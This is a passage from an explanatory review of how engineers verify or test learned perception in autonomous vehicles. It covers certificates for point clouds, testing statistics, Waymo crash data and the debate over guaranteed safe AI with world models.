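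Networks that process point clouds also differ from the racing car's controller, which receives 21 numbers in a fixed order. A point cloud has no natural order, and the number of points changes from scan to scan, so these networks usually group nearby points or sort them into small cells of space. A tiny shift can move a point into a different group or cell, which makes the output hard to bound. The output is also more complicated, since a detection network returns a list of boxes around objects instead of one steering angle.

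General verification tools lag in their support for point-cloud networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of network that the tool supports. These include networks for graphs, video and medical scans, but none designed for point clouds.

### What the certificates cover

Most certificates for point clouds concern classification, in which the network labels a single object from its points. A common technique is to split the points into many smaller clouds, classify each one and take a vote. If 70 out of 100 separate clouds are classified as "car", then "car" keeps its majority even if an attacker deletes any 19 points, because deleting a point can change only the vote of the cloud that contained it. *PointGuard* and *PointCert* (2023) use similar votes to tolerate a limited number of corrupted points. This is fairly close to the racing car's problem, where a few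 readings are completely wrong and the others are fine.

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) addresses small shifts of many points at once. The method forms 32 overlapping clouds of 128 points each, grouping points by their role in the object's overall shape instead of by distance. It still certified some objects at a total shift of 0.12, while randomized smoothing, an older method, certified none beyond 0.02.

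The total shift is the Euclidean distance between the original cloud and the shifted one. If all 1,024 points of an object move equally, a limit of 0.12 lets each point move less than 0.004. For a car 4 m long, scaled to a radius of 1 as is usual for such data, that is about 7.5 mm. A reflected ray moves a point far beyond this limit.

The argument also seems to have a gap. The proof sketch in the main text counts the points that change from one small cloud to another and concludes that a cloud with the same members gets the same label. But the members have moved slightly, and the classifier takes their new positions as input. The conclusion doesn't follow without a bound on how such movements affect the classifier's output.

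The data also make the task easier than perception in driving. Zhou and colleagues used computer-designed objects and scans of real ones, all already separated from their surroundings, whereas a car's perception system has to find the objects first.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies detection for networks that combine camera and lidar data. It gives lower bounds on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes when the scene changes in a specified way, such as by a rotation. It uses randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and draws a statistical conclusion from the results. The certificate applies to particular recorded scenes and doesn't cover what the vehicle does next. For detection networks without such a certificate, evidence of robustness comes from experiments, such as those in *Hi-ALPS* (2025), which tests six lidar detectors, and *Comprehensive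 Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Lidar without a learned detector

Lidar measures distance directly, so a vehicle can use it for some tasks without a neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a rover whose learned controller uses a camera, while a simpler safety controller uses only lidar. The safety software ignores points above the rover's height of 0.5 m and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45° to each side.

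Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a classical algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles. Earlier work had proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m, it would detect everything taller than half a metre at a distance of 20 m. From such a condition engineers can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. The algorithm doesn't identify the obstacle, so the car brakes for a cardboard box as it would for a child. A condition on height and distance also has to assume that the obstacle sends the laser light back.

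Yamamoto and colleagues prove error bounds for a different task, estimating how a car has moved by aligning two of its scans. Their algorithm looks for groups of four neighbouring points that form nearly the same shape in both scans, since four matched points are enough to determine a rotation and a shift. They compare it with a neural network that aligned one scan of a left turn correctly and the next one badly, although both showed almost the same area. The bounds hold if each of the four matches is correct to within a stated distance. They leave the user to judge whether this assumption is reasonable in a given place, and four matched points on a mirror image of the street would violate it.

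## Can testing alone show that perception is safe?

Most of the methods so far rely on an assumption that engineers can check only by measuring, such as that a network stays within its contract. Engineers could instead skip the proof, drive the vehicle for a long time and count its failures. This needs no model of the camera and works for a network of any size, but it can take an enormous amount of driving.

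### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence rule out every p that would make such a perfect record less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

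p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 safe runs, this gives a failure rate below 0.3%, which matches the earlier figure of at least 99.7% safe. If one of the 1,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.47%. The same rule works for hours or miles if the failure rate is constant.

### A billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. They calculate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement exempted software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini consider this unreasonable.

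In the same year, Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether testers could find a shortcut. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

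Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

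Another idea is to build two versions separately, test each one to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities, but this underestimates how often both fail if they tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose two perception networks each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Now suppose all the failures happen in fog, which is present 1% of the time. Each network then fails in one foggy hour out of 100, and both fail together once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini argue that, for software in general, a failure of one version makes a failure of the other more likely because some inputs are harder than others.

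If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is only 50%. An observer who needs a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already be almost that confident before the test begins, on the basis of other evidence.

### Miles without a death

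Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same arithmetic to cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% is harder, because it takes about 96 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before it had that many, and a safer one would have to drive even further. Less severe outcomes need much less driving. For reported injuries, which happen about 70 times as often as deaths, about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

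Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not collect enough evidence on deaths from test driving before releasing their cars. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

### What the largest published record shows

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. About 100 million of those miles came in the first half of 2026. But Waymo drove them after release, on public streets with paying passengers, so they don't contradict the argument that nobody could drive that many miles before release.

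Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers. We calculated some of the totals below from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The estimate for fatal crashes also uses a rate for human drivers from another study, described below.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
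| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | Yes |
| Head-on, airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Fatal | about 6 | between 0 and 3 | Not yet |

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its totals show only that at most about three of the crashes were fatal. If none were fatal, the fleet's record would be clearly better than that of human drivers. With three fatal crashes, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a record that good about 15% of the time.

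Results for a single city can also be misleading when crash counts are small. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers read 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

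The study also shows how quickly the data run out. It counted one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. For cyclists, the result fits anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. It counted no fatal crashes, but at the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles we would expect only 1.1, and a third of such fleets would have none. (This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. It also excludes motorways.)

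Insurance claims are consistent with this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

No such comparison is possible for Waymo's competitors, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. Teoh and colleagues note that other companies publish little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to.

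### What a crash count says about perception

These results are strong evidence about complete vehicles in certain cities, but much weaker evidence about perception, because a car can misjudge a distance many times without hitting anything and can crash even when its perception is perfect. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes. That leaves at most ten crashes to learn from about the car's mistakes, and some of those may have been unrelated to its sensors.

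In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. To find the cause, investigators would have to establish when the car detected the child and whether it could still have stopped, so the crash can't yet be counted as a perception failure.

The 3/n rule also suits perception poorly because it assumes a constant failure rate, whereas perception failures cluster in rare conditions. For example, a network might fail once in every ten hours of dense fog and never otherwise. If engineers test it for 30,000 hours in a city with dense fog in one hour out of 10,000, they will encounter about three hours of fog and have a 74% chance of seeing no failure. If they see none, the rule gives a bound of one failure in 10,000 hours, which is correct for that city. In a place with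 dense fog 1% of the time, the same network fails once in 1,000 hours, which is ten times the bound.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show that its cars would be safe in another climate. Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the data on human drivers cover snow. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

The rule also assumes independent trials, so it has the same problem with successive camera images as the Markov chains did. At 20 images a second, one hour of driving gives 72,000 images. If the network handles all of them correctly, 3/n seems to show an error rate below one in 24,000. But if the light and the scene change only about once a minute, the hour contains something like 60 separate trials, and the bound is 5%. Butler and Finelli's model treats every control cycle as an independent trial with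 the same failure probability, and they warn that the analysis becomes even harder if that probability varies.

### When the network changes

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. Engineers have to run the system for a long time again before they can be confident in the fix. A programmer can try to limit a fix to a few lines of code, but retraining a network can change all of its parameters. Retraining that improves perception in glare may therefore introduce a new weakness at dusk.

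Frequent retraining leaves few miles for testing each version, even with a large fleet. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in half a year and its developer retrains the network every month. Each version then drives about 17 million miles. If a version causes no fatal crash in that distance, the rule of three shows only that its fatal crash rate is below 18 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study.

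The older miles still count for something, because they show how good the developer is at producing safe versions. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% with earlier estimates of 64% and 55% for the same programme, and take this as a sign that the company has maintained its safety while the technology changed. But Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how far such a history can go. If n products of one method have all succeeded, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the next one succeeds with probability

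(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten safe versions in a row give a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one is safe. That is far below the reliability that a safety-critical system needs. This estimate also assumes that the developer knows the first ten were safe.

Later research combines evidence from driving with any confidence engineers can justify before a car goes on the road, and allows for changes in the car or its use. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers, calls this more realistic than counting miles alone, because nobody develops such a car without precautions. Strong safety claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

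### Simulators and searches

Simulation makes testing faster because engineers can run many copies at once and create rare conditions on demand. At real-time speed, 10,000 simulators would still need 34 years to cover three billion hours. A guided search saves more time by using each result to choose the next test, favouring situations where the vehicle nearly fails. Julian and colleagues' search, for example, found a failure of the taxiing aircraft that ordinary simulations had missed. But if a search finds nothing, 3/n no longer gives a failure rate, because the tests don't reflect how often each situation occurs in real use. The search may also have missed a failure that lies between two of its tests, or one caused by something the simulator doesn't model. Mitra and colleagues therefore class simulation and field testing as methods that work on full-scale systems but give no guarantee.

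Some simulators estimate a crash rate by reproducing situations about as often as they occur in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. However, the simulator gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test involved no perception errors.

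## Can learned perception be formally verified at all?

Part of the disagreement over whether engineers can verify learned perception comes from the word "verify", which can mean any of three things when applied to a perception system.

| What the claim is about | Example of the claim | How the vehicle can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | The classifier keeps its label when pixels change slightly | The label is wrong, or the next image differs by more than the proof allows |
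| A modelled control loop | The racing car keeps 30 cm from the walls if every lidar ray follows the formula | A shiny wall returns no echo |
| The vehicle in the world | This car will never hit anyone in this city | It can't, if the claim is true |

A proof is usually written M ⊨ P, which means that a model M satisfies a property P. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers often add an explicit description E of the surroundings, and the proof then covers M only in surroundings that fit E. In a claim about a modelled loop, M is the vehicle and E includes a model of the camera or of its errors. A claim about the world is stronger because it requires the vehicle to be safe in its actual surroundings, whether or not they fit E. Most of the dispute is about the extra premise needed to get from a proof about the loop to this stronger claim, which is that E allows everything the surroundings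 can do.

In a survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) similarly separates evidence about networks that predict the consequences of actions from evidence about the control loop and about operation. Yu warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety.

### Can anyone prove a match with the world?

Astorga and colleagues think that learned perception cannot be formally verified, because conformance to a perception contract depends on which images belong to which true states, and no formal specification records that. Suppose somebody wrote a formula describing every image the camera can take 5 m from the runway's centre line. A verifier could check the network against the formula, but the formula, however long, might be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare it with real images taken at the runway.

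In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early account of the safe-ball method, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the function that turns a state and an environment into an image. They see no sense in proving anything mathematically about this function, because nobody knows all of its inputs and some may change over time. They prove that the controller is safe with their approximation of perception, but offer only statistical evidence that the approximation fits.

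This argument also applies to the parts of a vehicle that engineers already verify. The steering equations might be wrong too, and someone has to drive the car to find out. Astorga and colleagues' own theorem assumes a model that includes every motion the real vehicle can make. They suggest, for example, letting the modelled car skid by up to a certain amount, without modelling how wet the road is. If engineers can assume a limit on skidding, it's hard to see why they can't assume a limit on what a camera records. If the argument rules out proofs about perception, it rules out all proofs about physical machines. In practice, though, a test driver can measure how far a car skids, while nobody has found an equally simple measurement for images.

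### Proofs about an explicit camera model

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to models that researchers have checked only on samples, and argue that engineers should write the camera model down explicitly. Machine vision researchers had geometric models of how cameras form images long before deep learning, but these were awkward for building systems that perform well. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore train the controller on data and use the geometric model only to verify it.

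The landing model has nine parameters, all of which an engineer can measure. Five describe the camera (its focal length, and the width and height of the image in both metres and pixels), and four describe the position, width and length of the runway. If a runway is 45 m wide instead of 40 m, the engineer changes one parameter and repeats the proof.

But writing an assumption down only makes it easier to check, not true. Checking how well a real camera fits the model means comparing the model with photographs, which are also samples. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's criticism of other models therefore applies to their own, though theirs is easier to check because it has nine measurable numbers and a fairly short list of omissions.

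### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the learned component may not need a formal specification. They propose that engineers instead specify what the whole system has to do, or at least a part of it large enough to specify precisely. For example, the requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" doesn't mention images.

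The *VERIFAI* toolkit (2019), which Ghosh and colleagues used to search for failures, checks only the requirement on the whole control loop, because its developers consider a formal specification of perception extremely difficult, if not impossible. Hsieh and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that the whole system may be easier to prove safe than the perception network, since a car moves smoothly and can survive an occasional misclassification.

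This gives the proof a property P, but it still needs a description E of the surroundings, which must now include the images. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables E should contain. The usual remedy is to over-approximate E, but they expect this to produce so many false alarms that the verification becomes useless.

They propose looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the vehicle can check efficiently while it drives. For perception, it is hard to meet both conditions at once. In the earlier lane example, a perception error of at most 1 is sufficient for safety, but the vehicle can't check it without knowing its true position. The vehicle can check that a light meter reads above some value, but this is sufficient only if someone has shown that perception errors stay small in such light.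 A monitor that relies on the same camera doesn't help, because when the camera system misses a cyclist, the monitor has no sign of one either. Seshia and colleagues had found suitable assumptions only in simple cases, and wrote that the approach needed more research to become practical.

They still want a specification of the learned component for testing, although an approximate one inferred from data would be enough. A perception contract is close to such a specification, but it again raises the question of whether the component conforms to it.

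### Are statistical claims the only meaningful ones?

Mitra and colleagues call probabilistic methods "perhaps the most natural" because the environment affects images at random and networks learn from data without any guarantee of complete accuracy. They don't dismiss other methods, but one could take their argument further. Everything we know about how a network handles real images comes from a sample of images, so a claim with no probability attached seems stronger than the evidence justifies.

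Perception software is hard to verify, whether or not it is learned, because nobody can fully describe the images it will receive. Once training ends, a network is a fixed function, so the proofs about the image classifier VGG16 are proofs in the same sense as those about hand-written code. The landing drone's marker-recognition software wasn't learned, but the researchers still had to measure its errors.

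Statistical claims also assume that future images will resemble the sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change are weak evidence of safety after it. And no sample can give the probability of a road sign that doesn't exist yet. Engineers can include such a sign in a worst-case model by allowing it any colour and shape, but they have no data from which to calculate how often it will appear. A statistical guarantee therefore also depends on a model, in this case a probability distribution.

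### Is a camera model like Newton's laws?

If every guarantee is relative to a model, the quality of the model decides how much the guarantee is worth. Engineers use Newton's laws in proofs about braking, for instance, and can check the result with a few test drives. A car with constant deceleration a stops from speed v within

distance = v² / (2a)

If the car stops within 20 m from 10 m/s, then a is 2.5 m/s², and the formula predicts 80 m from 20 m/s. One drive at 20 m/s can refute this. If the car actually needs 83 m, the error is 3 m, which is in the same unit as the safety requirement. Engineers can then allow for errors of this kind in the model:

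next state = f(state, command) + w, where |w| is at most some measured limit

The first image generator for the taxiing aircraft had 2.76 million parameters, while its 10,000 training images of 128 pixels contained 1.28 million values. With more than two parameters per value, a close fit to those images would be weak evidence of a close fit to others. New images are a better test, and the earlier results on them show that a generator's error can be measured, at least in places that have been photographed.

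That error is in pixel values, though, not in the unit of the safety requirement. Measuring the error in the controller's command, as Geng and colleagues do, gets closer to that unit. Predicting the error in new conditions is harder. On ice, the braking formula fails with the old value of a, but engineers can get a new value from a few drives on ice. The generator, however, has no parameter for a fuel truck parked beside the runway. To cover that case, engineers have to anticipate it, collect new images and retrain the generator.

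The number of parameters isn't decisive by itself. Akinwande and colleagues' colour model has tens of thousands, but engineers can measure its sun-height input and vary it much as they would vary road friction. The pinhole camera model is even closer to Newtonian mechanics because it has few parameters and its errors can be measured as distances in the image, though it predicts only where things appear.

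Ivanov and colleagues' lidar car crashed more often when the researchers left shiny surfaces uncovered. Covering the surfaces didn't change the car's mechanics, so the additional crashes are evidence against the lidar formula, not the equations of motion. The formula for a lidar ray is much simpler than any realistic model of a camera.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The same questions have come up in research on advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for very capable AI systems, and that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the specification relative to the world model. One of their examples is an autonomous car, whose world model covers traffic, weather and people,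 and comes partly from data. They would specify safety for the whole car even where nobody can formalise correct object detection. (Seshia is one of the paper's authors.)

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator is only at level 1, and the taxiing generator fits that description. Level 3 requires a full audit by human experts, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The paper places hand-made models of known surroundings at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the pinhole camera model, because Santa Cruz and Shoukry assume it rather than derive it from the optics of a real lens.

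Level 5 uses no world model, so the requirement has to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers might want this level for sensors, perhaps meaning a sensor's electronics, since they also discuss sensors that detect tampering. For images, the car would have to be safe whatever the camera delivers. In the braking example, the car meets this condition only in cells from which it rolls to a stop in time without braking, and a car that stays within those cells doesn't need a camera.

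To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that at each step the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε, provided it has been right so far. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

For the bound to reach 99% over an hour of driving at 20 images a second, ε must be below about one in seven million. The formula is correct, but showing that ε is this small requires measurements on a great many independent images.

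They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some approaches rely on fewer assumptions. Comparing crash rates, for example, requires no assumption about how a camera forms an image.

### What critics and defenders say about sensors

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that adequate models of the physical world will be available soon. Dickson uses autonomous vehicles as a test case because developers have spent heavily on them and lives depend on them. Even so, none comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash. The Perseverance lander reached Mars with software that engineers had formally checked for bugs, but by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

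Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. This is a real concern for perception, because changing one camera setting made the landing drone's contract unreliable. A proof for the old setting would no longer have described that drone. According to a comment published with Dickson's essay, the essay attacks stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make.

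Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can support a proof by showing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. Another example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but modeling it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This approximation has no proven error bound, but a monitor could detect when the measurements depart from the model and switch to a backup controller.

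This answer works better for table tennis than for cameras. The set of all possible images contains every image a camera can take, but it is too large to be useful, and it is hard to find a smaller set that still leaves nothing out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, had already criticised the approach in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration.

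Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is too harsh for a modelled camera. Akinwande and colleagues' braking proofs cover a range of generated images, and many of the proofs probably depend on what the network reads from those images. The criticism is stronger for a real camera, because even Ma and colleagues' guarantee for a physical miniature car depends on an unproved assumption about their generator.

The proposed monitor has a similar limitation. It can compare a table-tennis ball's predicted path with the path its sensors measure, but a car can check its estimated position in the lane this way only if it has a second source of information, such as satellite positioning or a lidar. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. However, if the guarantee depends on an assumption about something the vehicle can measure, a monitor is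 still useful because it can check whether that assumption holds.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied that engineers deal with a complicated world by designing systems that simple models can describe. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that their chips will behave as intended. An airport could apply the same idea to perception by painting machine-readable markers along its taxiways, but a city can't mark its pedestrians this way. Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, but he is concerned there with a powerful AI that searches for every weakness. Ordinary traffic is less hostile, and Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers even though, as Dickson points out, autonomous cars don't come with such proofs.

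### Cheaper proofs, same cameras

AI has since made some kinds of proof much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The UK research agency ARIA had already changed its programme on guaranteed safe AI, under Dalrymple, because AI was advancing so quickly. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems and turned to a broader set of mathematical tools. One of the guiding questions in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* is how to expand the types of systems that people can formally model.

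These developments fit Dickson's prediction that AI would help prove theorems, while the main difficulties would remain in modelling and specification. The proofs about the 123 libraries could start from an existing model because a processor's manual defines what each instruction in compiled code does, but no such manual exists for what a camera records on a wet road.

Verifiers have already proved properties of control loops that contain neural image generators. *AI and World Models* (2026) is therefore too strict in concluding that a world model with provable properties has to consist of symbolic AI or conventional software rather than neural networks. Verifiers haven't proved that those generators match a real camera, but a hand-written program would also have to be compared with one.

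Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that people can read and audit. This might save engineers much of the work of describing a runway or a street. They expect the main challenge to be making such world models predict accurately. Testing those predictions for a camera still requires photographs from the places where the vehicle will operate.
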